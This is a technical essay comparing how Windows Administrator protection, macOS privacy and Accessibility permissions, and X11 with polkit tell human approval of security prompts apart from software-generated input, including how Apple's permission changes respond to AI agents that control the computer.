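Administrator protection changes what the prompt asks for more than where it appears. Under ordinary UAC, an administrator only has to click. Administrator protection uses Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. In 2025 Microsoft recommended using Windows Hello with the feature, and spoofy wrote that administrators could choose between a prompt that asks for credentials (a biometric, a password or a PIN) and one that asks for simple confirmation. The 2026 overview describes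 the feature as enforcing verification with Windows Hello. If an organization chooses simple confirmation, the prompt provides no more assurance than a click.

A PIN, like a password, proves only that whoever or whatever entered it knew it. The secure desktop keeps ordinary programs from typing a PIN into the dialog, just as it keeps them from clicking a button there. A program that got past the secure desktop would still need to know the PIN. One advantage of a Windows Hello PIN over a password is that it works only on the device where the user set it up.

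A fingerprint or face scan is evidence that the right person was present, which injected input can't provide. A face scan may be weaker evidence that the person meant to approve the request, because people sit in front of their cameras all day but rarely rest a finger on the reader by accident. How much this matters depends on whether the dialog also waits for a click.

Windows Hello may accept a PIN even on a laptop with a fingerprint reader, so a successful approval doesn't prove that anyone touched the reader. The prompt resists automated input only as well as the weakest method it allows.

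### How a "security boundary" lost the name

Microsoft first described Administrator protection in much stronger terms than it uses now. In January 2025, spoofy wrote that the main priority was a strong security boundary between elevated and ordinary programs. In May, Microsoft listed a "new security boundary with separate profile" first among its design highlights and said it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon".

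Microsoft listed a preview of Administrator protection in its update of October 28, 2025. On November 17 it postponed the feature to an unspecified date, according to a forum copy of the change log, *KB5067036 Windows 11 Cumulative Update Preview build 26100.7019 (24H2) and 26200.7019 (25H2)* (2025). In January 2026, Microsoft added a note to its May article explaining that it had found a reliability problem during testing and had disabled the feature everywhere, including in test builds.

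It came back to test builds on March 6, 2026, off by default, with Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). In June, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained an entry for an access-control flaw in the feature, which later builds of Windows fix, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026) records. (INCIBE is Spain's national cybersecurity institute.)

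The gradual general rollout of Administrator protection began on August 27, 2026, and the feature is still off by default. Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that it "is not classified as a formal security boundary". They describe it as hardening against attacks that gain extra rights, and do not explain the change of wording.

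Microsoft's label for Administrator protection doesn't change the hidden account, the temporary token or the prompt, but it does affect how the company handles newly discovered flaws. Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for a reported Windows vulnerability if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft by default leaves the flaw to be considered for a later version of Windows, though it can make exceptions.

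Those criteria don't list Administrator protection as a boundary or as a feature that Microsoft commits to fixing. Microsoft didn't add it in the May 2026 revision, a year after calling it a boundary. An organization that turns it on therefore can't count on Microsoft to fix a bypass quickly.

Some flaws might still qualify under other parts of the criteria, which commit Microsoft to protecting one user's code and data from another user, and a process from unauthorized processes. The hidden account is technically a different user, so a researcher could argue that a bypass crosses one of those boundaries. It is hard to predict whether Microsoft would agree. Russinovich had already declined to count elevation with another account's password as a boundary, and Microsoft says Administrator protection works on the same principles.

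Microsoft formally commits to fixing flaws that let an attacker forge, phish or break Windows Hello credentials to impersonate a user. This covers the fingerprint check in the prompt, but Microsoft does not explicitly make the same commitment for the separation between the approved program and everything else on the desktop.

Microsoft has so far done more than it promised. It fixed all nine of the flaws that Google Project Zero reported, and Administrator protection was part of a bounty program for test versions of Windows. But Microsoft made those fixes while it was preparing a feature it had advertised as a security boundary. Google Project Zero thought more rigorous testing would have caught many of the old UAC problems sooner, and it hoped Microsoft would treat any further UI Access flaws as vulnerabilities to be fixed. The August wording does not commit Microsoft to doing that.

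There has been little sign since September that Administrator protection will soon become standard. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of "baseline protection", which gives a single yes-or-no answer to whether a computer meets Microsoft's security requirements. *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (Microsoft, 2026) lists eight requirements, and Administrator protection isn't one of them. All eight concern hardware, startup, drivers or the core of the system, so the omission may reflect the scope of the first version more than Microsoft's opinion of the feature. Microsoft says the list will grow and plans to make baseline protection generally available in 2027.

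For now, Administrator protection is off until someone, usually an organization's IT department, turns it on. It is available for the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11. It does not yet cover Windows Server or the Windows computers that Microsoft rents out in its cloud, where Microsoft advises giving people standard accounts.

### The four questions with the mode turned on

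With Administrator protection on and the other settings at their defaults, an ordinary program can't read the prompt, for the same reason as under UAC. According to Microsoft's Vista-era guidance for developers of accessibility tools, these tools may need access to protected system dialogs, and the UI Access setting in the manifest provides it. An organization that moves the prompt to the ordinary desktop should therefore assume that every program with UI Access can read the prompt.

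It is less clear whether a UI Access program can also answer the prompt. Microsoft writes that these programs require so much trust because they have to be able to respond to elevation prompts. But spoofy wrote that an attacker could not manipulate the Administrator protection prompt with a UI Access token alone. The two statements are consistent if a tool on the ordinary desktop cannot reach a prompt on the secure desktop. Even a tool that can reach the dialog must supply the required input, and it can enter a known PIN but cannot provide a fingerprint.

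Any program can still draw a window that looks like a Windows Hello prompt. A program that imitates the PIN box can collect the user's PIN, but it gets nothing reusable when the user touches the fingerprint reader. A user who always approves with a fingerprint also has reason to be suspicious if a PIN box appears instead. The prompt's labels are no more informative than those under UAC.

The greatest improvement is on the last question, whether a program can get the same result without the prompt. Silent elevation is nearly gone, and so are the shared settings through which ordinary programs could influence elevated ones. The remaining route is through a window that the user has already approved. Windows asks before it creates an administrator token and doesn't ask again when the program uses it, so a program with UI Access can operate an elevated command prompt without further approval,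 as a screen reader must be able to do.

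## How macOS security prompts treat software-generated clicks

macOS shows its security prompts on the user's ordinary desktop. When an app wants the camera or an installer wants administrator rights, a system process draws the dialog among the windows of all the other running programs. macOS has no equivalent of the Windows secure desktop for these prompts, so it has to judge the input instead. For every click on "Allow", it needs some way to tell whether a person made it.

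macOS leaves most decisions about personal data to the user, as Martel, Yancey and Jacobson explained in *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security* (2018), an Apple talk for developers. Users make some of these decisions explicitly, such as by answering a consent dialog or changing a security setting. They make others during ordinary work, because macOS also infers their intent when they choose a file in an "Open" dialog or drag it onto an app. A program that can click and drag could make all these decisions for the user.

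### From the trackpad to the "Allow" button

Suppose the utility from the opening example runs on a Mac and tries to read the user's photo library. macOS holds up the request and shows a prompt, and the user clicks "Allow" on the trackpad. Apple's *CGEvent* describes most of the click's route:

1. The trackpad's driver creates a low-level event and puts it in the queue of the window server, the system process that manages windows and distributes input.
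2. The window server turns this into a "Quartz event" and adds the details needed to deliver it.
3. The window server sends the event to the process that owns the window. Here, that is the system process that drew the prompt.
4. Inside that process, Apple's interface code picks out the right window and searches its contents for whatever is under the pointer, which Ledet (2009), in *User Events in Cocoa*, called hit testing. It finds the "Allow" button.

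Programs can observe or alter the stream of input with filters called event taps. Apple's *CGEventTapLocation* lists the places where a tap can go: where device events enter the window server, where device and remote-control events enter the user's login session, and where the window server has addressed events to an application. Programs can also post their own events into the stream. Only programs running as root, the Unix administrator account, can place a tap where events enter the window server, according to Apple's *tapCreate(tap:place:options:eventsOfInterest:callback:userInfo:)*.

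The user's input passes through a tap that alters events before it reaches applications. In *macOS application hangs if accessibility changed while using CGEventTap*, one developer reported that mouse clicks stopped working after a user withdrew the app's accessibility permission while its tap was running, and did not work again until the Mac was restarted.

Apple could not simply discard software-generated events. It designed event taps for accessibility, and Apple's *Quartz Event Services* gives the example of a program for someone with a language impairment. The program collects the person's keystrokes, checks each word against a dictionary and reads it aloud. If the person accepts the word, the program posts the keystrokes for delivery to the application in front. The application therefore receives only software-generated events, even though the person typed and confirmed every word.

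macOS has to check which program sent an event as well as whether software made it. The event's fields are weak evidence of the sender, because a program can set the source and other fields of the events it creates. The best time to check is when the event is posted, because a program has to call a system function to post it and the system can identify the process making the call. Apple eventually put its main check there, after several years of trying to protect individual dialogs.

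### What each prompt asks for

macOS privacy prompts come from a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). A prompt appears the first time an app tries to use a protected resource, such as the user's contacts, photos or microphone, and requires only a click to answer. TCC records the answer, so the user sees one prompt per app for each kind of data. This is convenient, but a single false click can give an app lasting access.

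macOS blocks access to some data without showing a prompt. Since 2018, an app's attempt to open Mail's database directly has failed unless the user has already approved the app in the settings or an organization has done so on a managed Mac. This leaves no dialog for a program to click through, though it might try to operate the settings instead.

The programming interface behind macOS administrator prompts goes back at least to Brouwer (2001), who presented it in *Security* as a central way to check whether an operation is permitted, using installers as the example. The prompts ask for an administrator's password or, on Macs with a fingerprint reader, a touch using Touch ID. Even administrators must supply one of these, whereas Windows by default asks them only for a click. Because the prompt also accepts a password, Touch ID has the same weakness as Windows Hello.

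A keychain prompt appears when an app requests an item from the keychain, where macOS stores passwords for websites and applications. Users could once approve the request with a click, but since October 2017 they have had to enter their password.

### Secure keyboard entry

Prompts that ask for a password bring back the risk that another program will record it. macOS protects against this with secure keyboard entry, which developers call secure event input. An app turns it on while the user types something sensitive, and until the app turns it off, only the application in front can read the keystrokes. The block applies even to apps that the user has allowed to monitor the keyboard, according to *Finding the app/process that’s using Secure Input*, a post by someone who relies on such apps.

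Terminal, the macOS command-line app, has a setting that provides the same protection. Tenable's *5.10 Ensure Secure Keyboard Entry Terminal.app Is Enabled*, an entry in a security checklist, recommends turning it on to reduce the risk from keyloggers, but warns that legitimate tools that intercept the keyboard will stop working in Terminal.

The protection sometimes stays on after it should have ended. Text expanders, which replace a typed abbreviation with a longer phrase, then stop working everywhere. macOS records which process is responsible, but the record can be wrong. *kCGSSessionSecureInputPID wrong when secure event input enabled from background app*, a bug report to Apple from a developer of TextExpander, describes how TextExpander names the wrong app, the user quits that app without fixing the problem, and the user gets angry at TextExpander.

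Secure keyboard entry doesn't establish that a person is doing the typing. That is left to the input filter.

### From single dialogs to a general rule

macOS security prompts originally accepted software-generated clicks. Apple then changed some authorization dialogs to detect and block synthetic events, but each change protected only certain dialogs.

The security researcher Patrick Wardle repeatedly found gaps in the filter. Digital Guardian's *macOS Bug Yet Again Allows for Bypass of Security Protections* counted four such flaws by 2019, the earliest of them in the 2015 version of the system. eWeek's *Apple Updates macOS High Sierra With Patches for Two Critical Flaws* reported that Wardle demonstrated in September 2017 that an app could take passwords from the keychain. Apple (2017) responded on October 5 by making the keychain prompt ask for the user's password. That fix didn't improve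 the filter, but it meant that a click alone was no longer enough to approve the prompt.

In 2018 Wardle showed at two conferences that software could still get past Apple's protections against synthetic events. That autumn Apple released macOS Mojave with a general block on them.

Martel and colleagues had announced the block in June, between the two conferences. They said users now had to make decisions in so many parts of the system that protecting dialogs one at a time no longer worked. Mojave reversed the default, so that only processes the user had specifically approved could send input events, regardless of the target window.

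At the device level, the rule restricts functions that post events and set the pointer's position. At a higher level, it restricts posting Quartz events and creating taps that can modify them. Taps that only listen were exempt at first, but a year later macOS Catalina began requiring the user to confirm keyboard monitoring too, according to mackuba.eu's *Advances in macOS Security*.

In June 2019 Wardle reported that a flaw in how Mojave verified certain trusted apps let unauthorized software generate clicks anyway. Apple confirmed receiving the report but had not announced a fix when SecurityWeek published *Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* (2019).

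For compatibility, Apple kept a list that exempted particular versions of the trusted apps from the new restrictions. Microsoft had a similar experience with the Windows programs it allowed to elevate silently. Both companies made a strict rule, exempted some software they considered safe, and then had to worry about what other programs could make that software do. Wardle thought Apple's patches were often incomplete, but the 2019 flaw was in the exemption, so it is not evidence against blocking by default.

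The block is still in force. In January 2026, a user on Apple's support forum explained the "is not allowed to send keystrokes" error that a script gets when it lacks approval. The thread, *Kurzbefehle ist nicht berechtigt, Tastatureingaben zu senden* (2026), is about Apple's own Shortcuts app running into the same restriction. Windows gives a program no such explanation when UIPI discards its injected input.

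### What an approved app can do to a prompt

The default block stops the utility from clicking "Allow" unless the user has given it the Accessibility permission in the system settings, which lets it control the computer. An app that already has this permission might request another, such as microphone access, and click "Allow" when the prompt appears.

Apple does not document whether its protected dialogs accept that click.

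The closest thing to an official answer comes from Martel and colleagues, who said that approved processes "effectively impersonate" the user. Taken literally, this means that macOS treats an approved app's click like the user's own, including on prompts. The 2019 flaw also suggests this. According to SecurityWeek, clicks from the apps on Apple's compatibility list worked on privacy prompts in Mojave. Apple, rather than the user, had exempted those apps, so the case isn't identical, but it shows that the prompts had no separate filter that rejected all synthetic clicks.

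Before Mojave, Apple built filters into some dialogs, and it never said that Mojave removed them. Some prompts may therefore block clicks that the general rule allows.

Reports from makers of remote-control software are ambiguous evidence of whether macOS filters software-generated clicks in its settings. TeamViewer's *Remote control a Mac* warns that TeamViewer cannot grant itself the permissions it needs, and that nobody can grant them through a TeamViewer connection. This could be because macOS filters those clicks, or because TeamViewer can't move the pointer at all until it has permission.

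Apple hasn't published a rule on whether an approved app can click "Allow" on a privacy prompt, so for now it is sensible to assume that it can. For administrator and keychain prompts, the app would also need the password, and Apple doesn't document whether they accept typing from approved software.

More apps may be able to generate clicks than users realize. In *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*, Apple developer-support engineer Quinn explained that macOS has one privilege for posting events, another for listening to them, and a third, full Accessibility, which also lets an app examine the interfaces of other apps. The settings list both posting and full Accessibility under "Accessibility". The developer who asked the question had made a clipboard manager that needed to send only Command-V to paste the user's selection, but the user has to approve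 it for posting events in general, including clicks.

### Filtering compared with a separate desktop

A separate desktop protects the dialogs it covers better than an input filter does, because it isolates the prompt from every program on the ordinary desktop, including programs that draw over windows or record the screen. An input filter doesn't block the clicks that result from Jim's false pointer, because a person makes them. Mojave restricts one way of moving the pointer, which helps against a related trick, but the prompt still shares the screen with everything else.

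A filter also has to cover every way software can generate a click, and up to 2018 macOS repeatedly missed some. The Windows secure desktop has this problem too, since Windows needs UIPI to keep injected input away from the consent dialog, but there the filter is a second layer of protection.

Filtering protects far more of the system, though. Windows leaves most dialogs on the ordinary desktop, where medium-integrity programs can click each other's buttons. On a Mac, an unapproved program can't send clicks to any other program. This protects the settings, a banking app's "Confirm" button, and the "Open" dialogs and drags that users rely on to show what they want to do. Switching to another desktop each time a user opened a file would be impractical.

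Filtering is also easier for people who depend on assistive technology or remote help. If the prompts accept input from their approved tool, they can keep using it and don't need a special arrangement for a desktop that the tool can't access.

That convenience depends on a single decision. A Mac user who allows an app to control the computer may also have allowed it to answer prompts, and macOS doesn't make this explicit. Windows grants UI Access only to signed apps installed by an administrator, and it still shows the elevation prompt on a separate desktop. A system could combine the two designs by filtering input everywhere and moving its few most dangerous prompts to a separate desktop. Apple relies on passwords and fingerprints for that extra protection.

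### The four questions on macOS

Since Catalina, a program has needed permission to read a prompt through a screen recording. macOS 27 may add another permission. During testing, a developer of remote-support software found a new "Remote Desktop" entry in the privacy settings, separate from screen recording, and described it in *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status*. Full Accessibility access is another way to read a prompt, since it lets an app examine other apps' interfaces, and Quinn mentioned no exception for system prompts. As on Windows, an app needs none of these permissions to detect that a prompt it triggered is showing.

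A program can't answer a prompt with synthetic input unless it has been approved. An approved program can probably answer prompts that require only a click, but it would need the password for prompts that ask for one.

Any program can imitate a macOS prompt. No part of the screen is reserved for genuine dialogs, and users have no secure attention key to press before they type a password. A fake administrator prompt could therefore collect a real password, though not a reusable fingerprint. Genuine privacy prompts include the developer's explanation of why the app requests access. Apple requires this explanation for apps built with its tools for Mojave or later, but macOS can't verify it.

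Apple has closed several ways for apps to get protected data without a prompt. Before macOS Mojave, an app could avoid the prompt for contacts or photos by reading the files directly or by sending commands to another app to fetch the data. Mojave began asking the user about both, except when the command was harmless, such as opening a web address.

Programs with access to the whole disk could also get around the prompts by altering the TCC file in which macOS stores a user's privacy decisions. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 moved this file to a protected location where such programs can't modify it. macOS 27 came out in September 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces macOS 27 Golden Gate With New Siri* (2026).

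An app with the Accessibility permission can still get around the prompts. For example, it doesn't need access to Mail's database, because it can open Mail and read the messages in the window.

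## The macOS permission to control the computer

An app with the Accessibility permission can open Mail and read its windows, so it has little need for most other privacy permissions. How macOS grants the Accessibility permission therefore matters more than the design of any single prompt.

### An alert without an "Allow" button

When a window manager, a utility that moves and resizes other apps' windows, first tries to control another app, macOS shows an alert. According to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, the user can click "Deny" or "Open System Settings". Neither button grants the permission. The second only opens the settings, where the user has to find the window manager in a list under Privacy & Security and turn on its switch. If the app isn't in the list, the user can add it by hand.

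Apple doesn't explain in its guide why users must grant this permission in the settings, but the requirement makes sense given the risk. A mistaken click on "Allow" in a microphone prompt gives an app access to the microphone, whereas the same mistake here would let the app make its own clicks and perhaps answer later prompts. Granting permission in the settings takes several actions in different places, which a hurried user is unlikely to complete by accident and an unapproved program can't complete because macOS blocks its clicks.

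Opening System Settings and turning on the switch doesn't show that the user understood the request. Apple advises people to approve only apps they know and trust, and warns that approval also gives an app access to their contacts, calendar and other information. But legitimate apps have to tell users how to find the switch, so the same instructions from a malicious app don't look suspicious.

### Posting, listening, recording and full control

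macOS keeps several related permissions apart. Before macOS 27 renamed some of the settings, they looked like this:

| Permission | What it lets an app do | Where the user grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Accessibility | Read other apps' interfaces and operate their controls | Accessibility |
| Event posting | Generate clicks and keystrokes | Accessibility |
| Event listening | Receive input meant for other apps | Input Monitoring |
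| Screen recording | Capture what other apps display | Screen & System Audio Recording |

Having one of these permissions doesn't guarantee having the others. OpenClaw, software that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer, checks for full Accessibility, event posting and screen recording separately. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* explains that this is why an agent's screenshots can succeed while its clicks and typing fail.

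An app that can post events and record the screen can find a button and click it without full Accessibility.

Permission to monitor keystrokes doesn't let an app answer approval dialogs, but it does expose whatever the user types outside secure keyboard entry. Some legitimate apps need this permission. Unclack, for example, mutes the microphone while the user types, so it has to monitor keystrokes all the time. Nick Heer, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *System & App Protection Override*, expects Apple would say that it has no good technical way to tell such an app from a keylogger. If that is true, the user has to decide whether to allow the app.

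### What TCC records

TCC keeps a database with a record for each switch. *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, an article by a security researcher, describes the database's main columns: the app that asked, the service it asked for, and the user's answer. For Apple Events, the messages one app uses to command another, the record also names the app that receives the commands. A user can therefore let a script command Mail without letting it command Photos. The Accessibility permission long had no such limit, so one answer covered control of every app on the Mac.

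According to OpenClaw, TCC ties a permission to the app's code signature, its location on disk and its bundle identifier, a fixed internal name such as ai.openclaw.mac. If any of the three changes, macOS treats the app as new. Malware therefore can't obtain the window manager's permission just by copying its name.

This strictness inconveniences developers. If they build an app without a proper certificate, every build has a new identity, and macOS doesn't apply the earlier grants to it. A switch can also appear on while the record behind it refers to an older build. The user then has to remove the app from the list, add it again and restart it.

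After a user denies a screen recording request, macOS doesn't show that prompt again, so an app can't wear the user down by asking repeatedly.

### Child processes and a shared Node.js

When a program starts a child process that tries something needing permission, macOS has to find the "responsible code", meaning the code whose permissions count. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the Apple engineer Quinn explained that macOS generally finds this code by following the chain from child to parent.

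Quinn tested this on macOS 15.7.1 with a small app that monitors input. The first attempt brought up an alert, and Quinn turned on Input Monitoring for the app in the settings. Quinn then moved the monitoring to a child process, which worked without a new alert.

The developer who had started the thread got a different result. Their launcher app had permission to record the screen, monitor input and use Accessibility, but the Python child process it started did not receive those permissions, even though the same developer had signed both. Quinn said that a child process can do things that break the chain, and that macOS sometimes doesn't follow the chain as one might expect. A user can't tell from a switch in the settings exactly which processes it covers.

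Inheritance is still a reasonable rule, because without it users would see prompts about helper programs they had never heard of. The drawback is that users approve code they have never seen, and OpenClaw's documentation gives an example in which that code could be almost anything.

The example concerns Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In practice it could go like this:

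1. A developer installs Node.js with a package manager such as Homebrew. It includes one executable file, called node, which runs all of the developer's scripts.
2. The developer runs an automation script that clicks through another app. The process that macOS has to identify is node. The script is only a text file that node reads.
3. If macOS attributes the request to node, and not to the Terminal app that started it, the developer turns on a switch labelled "node".
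4. A month later, the developer installs an unrelated package, perhaps one that formats dates, and runs it with the same copy of Node.js. The package may inherit the ability to operate the desktop, and macOS has no reason to ask again.

The code signature doesn't help, because the node file hasn't changed. OpenClaw recommends treating a permission entry for Node.js as permission for everything that runs through that copy of it, and removing the entry if the user approved it by accident. The permission should go to a signed app with its own bundle identifier.

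Microsoft excluded the Windows command prompt from silent elevation because of this kind of risk. macOS leaves the decision about node to the user, who sees only the name "node" in a list.

### A real prompt in another app's name

The "node" label is accurate, if not very informative. A genuine macOS prompt could once carry a false one. Until Apple fixed CVE-2025-31250 in macOS 15.5 in 2025, an app could make macOS show a privacy prompt that named one app and apply the user's answer to another, according to *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*

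A user could deliberately click "Allow" for an app they trusted and give microphone access to another they had never heard of. macOS drew the dialog and a person clicked it, so a filter against synthetic input had nothing to block. A trusted path also requires the dialog to describe the request truthfully, and this dialog did not.

Apple treated the flaw as a vulnerability. It released updates for the older macOS Ventura and Sonoma on the same day as 15.5, but later confirmed to the researcher that neither would get this fix.

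The extra step required to grant the Accessibility permission should offer some protection against this kind of error, because the user turns on a switch in a list of apps and can see which app will receive the permission.

### Managed Macs in macOS 27

Organizations that manage their employees' Macs used to be able to send out a configuration profile, a file of settings, that gave an app the Accessibility permission without the employee doing anything. Apple began phasing this out in macOS 26.2. According to documentation that Quinn quoted in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, macOS 27 removes it.

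Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, published in June, describes the replacement. The organization lists the permissions an app needs, which can include Accessibility, camera, microphone and location. When the employee first opens the app, macOS shows one prompt for the whole list. The prompt includes the organization's name, the app's name and the organization's reason for the request. The default button, "Allow," grants all the permissions at once. "Not Now" leads to the usual separate prompts.

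Apple argues that ordinary prompts arrive at awkward moments with no default answer, so employees choose wrongly and then call for support. That is probably true, but the result is odd. Users can't grant Accessibility from the alert on a private Mac, but on a company Mac they can grant it with one click on a preselected button. OpenClaw's own app instead preselects "Cancel" when it asks users to confirm turning on computer control. The organization's vouching for the software justifies some of the difference, but a click is still little evidence that the employee thought about the answer.

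### Security tools that employees can switch off

Makers of managed security tools objected instead to asking the employee at all. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, one developer explained that their product needs Accessibility for its core functions, and asked for a way to provide it that doesn't depend on each employee's consent. Another developer's program runs in the background without windows, so it never launches in a way that would let macOS show the new prompt.

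A customer made the same complaint in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. The customer said that employees could now disable security tools such as Digital Guardian, and that the company would have to write its own scripts to detect this. The customer wanted Apple to let organizations lock the permission on company Macs.

Quinn replied that the change was deliberate and that Apple expected users to be able to turn the permission off: "We really want the user to be in control here." Quinn also encouraged the developers to report the problems formally.

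The objection has some force, because the employer owns the computer and a tool meant to stop employees from leaking data is less useful if they can switch it off. Automated input may add a further risk, since a program that already controls the Mac might be able to turn off the tool's switch. Quinn's answer doesn't explain why the employer shouldn't decide.

But the same permission lets a company's software read whatever its employees have open, and employees might reasonably want a say in that. One developer in the thread needed Accessibility only to read the title of the front window for "session analytics".

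Tests of the new rule didn't entirely match the documentation. In the fifth beta of macOS 27, one team found that macOS accepted a profile but ignored the Accessibility part. Another found that the profile still worked on a freshly erased Mac, but that turning the switch off and on again broke the permission. In a later report, profiles worked and the employee could turn the switch off and on normally. For command-line programs, the switch was locked on, which the developer thought was a bug. Apple has documented the ability as removed, so an organization would be unwise to depend on it.

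### From one broad permission to a choice of apps

The fifth test version also added new prompts about "Device Control and Data Access". On a forum for users of Jamf, a Mac management product, dmccluskey (2026), in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, could find no way to manage them. In September, after the general release, another member replied that Jamf had a template for the new setting.

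Apple renamed the "Accessibility" permission "Device Control and Data Access". Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes the description that users see in macOS 27.2. The abilities it lists include sending email, editing photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. Most people could not have inferred any of this from the old name. The new name was clearer, but users still had to grant all of these abilities or none.

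Apple changed that in a test version of macOS 27.3 on November 16, 2026, by splitting the permission in two. "Accessibility" is now meant for assistive technologies, whose developers can ask Apple for an entitlement that keeps the earlier approval process. Other apps that control the computer need "System & App Protection Override". The user can choose which apps such a program may control, for example Mail but not Messages, and can make it ask every time. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app is controlling another. Permissions that users granted earlier remain in effect.

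Apple split Mac app permissions partly because of AI agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that Apple had earlier warned that increasingly autonomous agents would raise the risks of giving apps access to the whole disk.

For approval dialogs, the most important of these changes is that the user can choose which apps a program may control. A program limited to Safari and Mail should be unable to click a prompt that a system process draws, or to turn on switches in System Settings, though Apple hasn't said so explicitly. If the user bypasses the protections instead, the app can fully control the Mac, see every window and capture every keystroke, according to the Apple support document that Viticci (2026) quotes in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. The powers that the user has to confirm also include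 control of the Mac's settings, where users grant permissions.

Many developers dislike the new approval process. Wojciech Kulik, whom Tsai quotes, counted nine clicks and complained that the dialog frightens people without explaining what the permission is for. The maker of Maccy, a clipboard manager that only needs to simulate Command-V, expects more complaints from users. The settings confused Tsai because the "Accessibility" page still warns that apps can "control apps as if they were you".

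Viticci, who had feared worse, argued that experts can click through the warnings while everyone else can now grant less access. He seems right about the choice of apps, but the menu bar indicator is less convincing. The blogger John Gruber found that his utilities kept it on all the time, and thought this would make him more likely to miss an app that was misusing its access. Users have also found a hidden setting that removes the indicator.

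The design isn't final. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, December 4, 2026) describes another addition, "Private Folders", which lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

### Data that macOS refuses without asking

macOS 27 also removed a prompt. Mac apps can keep their files in containers, folders that macOS reserves for them. In macOS 15, an app that tried to open a container belonging to another developer's app caused a prompt. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes Apple's release notes for the new version, which state that such an attempt "no longer prompts the user for authorization". The notes describe the access as "denied by default", though the user can manage it in the Privacy & Security settings. Apps from the same developer can still share files.

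If macOS never shows a prompt, a program can't approve it by clicking or by imitating the user. The user has to make the decision in the settings, as with the Accessibility permission. The disadvantage is that they may never learn there was a decision to make. For example, if two apps share data and their developer sells one to another company, the apps can end up with different developer identities and stop sharing. The user may then think the data is lost.

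Apple moved the user's TCC database to protected storage but left the separate system-wide database where it was. According to a reader's comment on *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, both can still be changed on a Mac whose owner has turned off System Integrity Protection, which normally guards such files.

### The four questions for this permission

An app can check whether it has the Accessibility permission, so it hardly needs to read the macOS alert. OpenClaw's app, for example, updates its display as soon as the user returns from the settings.

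No program can approve the request from the standard alert, and an unapproved program can't operate the switch. An app that already controls the whole Mac might be able to turn on the switch for another app. Requiring a password would help prevent this. Tsai (2026) found in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that macOS asks for a password before giving an app access to the whole disk.

A program gains very little by imitating the alert. A fake alert can send the user to the real settings, but the user still has to turn on a switch for the app that will benefit. A misleading label is more dangerous, whether it comes from a flaw like CVE-2025-31250 or from an entry like "node" that covers far more than the user intended to allow.

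A program can control a Mac without triggering the alert if it runs inside another program the user has already approved. Windows gives UI Access only to programs whose developers built them to request it, while a Mac user can give the control permission to a general-purpose program that runs other people's code.

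## X11, where programs share the keyboard and screen

By default, a program connected to an X11 display can watch and control the other programs there without anyone's approval. X11 has no equivalent of the macOS Accessibility permission.

In X11, one server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Every program with a window is a client, which sends the server requests such as "create a window" and receives events such as "key pressed". A password dialog is a client too, and so is the window manager, which places and frames the other clients' windows.

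The server checks a program only when it connects. Usually the program has to present a "cookie", a secret string stored in the user's home directory, where any ordinary program the user starts can read it. After that, the server by default does nothing to protect connected programs from one another, according to *Security Ideas* by the X developer Keith Packard.

### What any client may do

*Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996) examined the protocol's 120 requests for ways a malicious client could do harm once connected. Such a client could copy the contents of another client's window, check which keys were down at any moment, move the keyboard focus to a window of its own, or draw a window that resembled another program's. X11 allowed all of this by design, and window managers and screenshot tools depend on some of the same requests.

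A client can also generate input, in two ways that differ in what the receiving program can tell about it.

One way a program can fake input is to send an event directly to a particular window. The server sets one bit in such an event to mark it as sent by a client, so the receiver can recognize and discard it. Wiggins warned that nobody could assume programs would check this bit. The terminal program xterm does check it. Its manual, quoted in Weimer's *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol* (2005), describes accepting such events as "a very large security hole".

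The second way is XTEST, an extension for testing the X server without a person at the keyboard. A client specifies a key, mouse button or pointer position, and the server handles the simulated event "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred", Drake writes in *XTEST Extension Protocol*. These events don't carry the mark that xterm looks for. The automation tool xdotool uses XTEST, according to *XTEST extension*, a programming library's documentation.

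X11 has no counterpart to UIPI. If someone opens a terminal and becomes root in it, any other client on the display can type commands there.

### A polkit dialog on a shared display

Linux desktops commonly leave decisions about privileged actions to a service called polkit. Suppose a disk utility with ordinary rights wants to format a drive. Arch Linux's *polkit*, a manual page, and the developer documentation from polkit describe what happens:

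1. The utility asks a privileged disk service to format the drive.
2. The disk service asks polkit's central process, polkitd, whether the utility is authorized.
3. polkitd looks up the policy for that action. The policy can allow it, refuse it, or require authentication by the user or an administrator.
4. If authentication is required, polkitd calls the authentication agent, a program supplied by the desktop environment, which shows a password dialog.
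5. The user types the password. A privileged part of the agent reports the result to polkitd, and the disk service formats the drive.

The utility never receives root rights, and it can't report the user's agreement to polkitd itself, because that report has to come from the privileged part. The dialog is the weak point because the agent draws it on the same display as the utility's window.

If the dialog had only an "Allow" button, the utility could approve its own request with one XTEST click, but the utility doesn't have the password. David Zeuthen, who wrote polkit, defended the password request in *Make authentication dialogs system-modal and improve wording/design*, a discussion that Ancell (2009) started. He argued that, without special hardware, the way to check for a human is to ask for something that the human knows and that isn't available in the login session.

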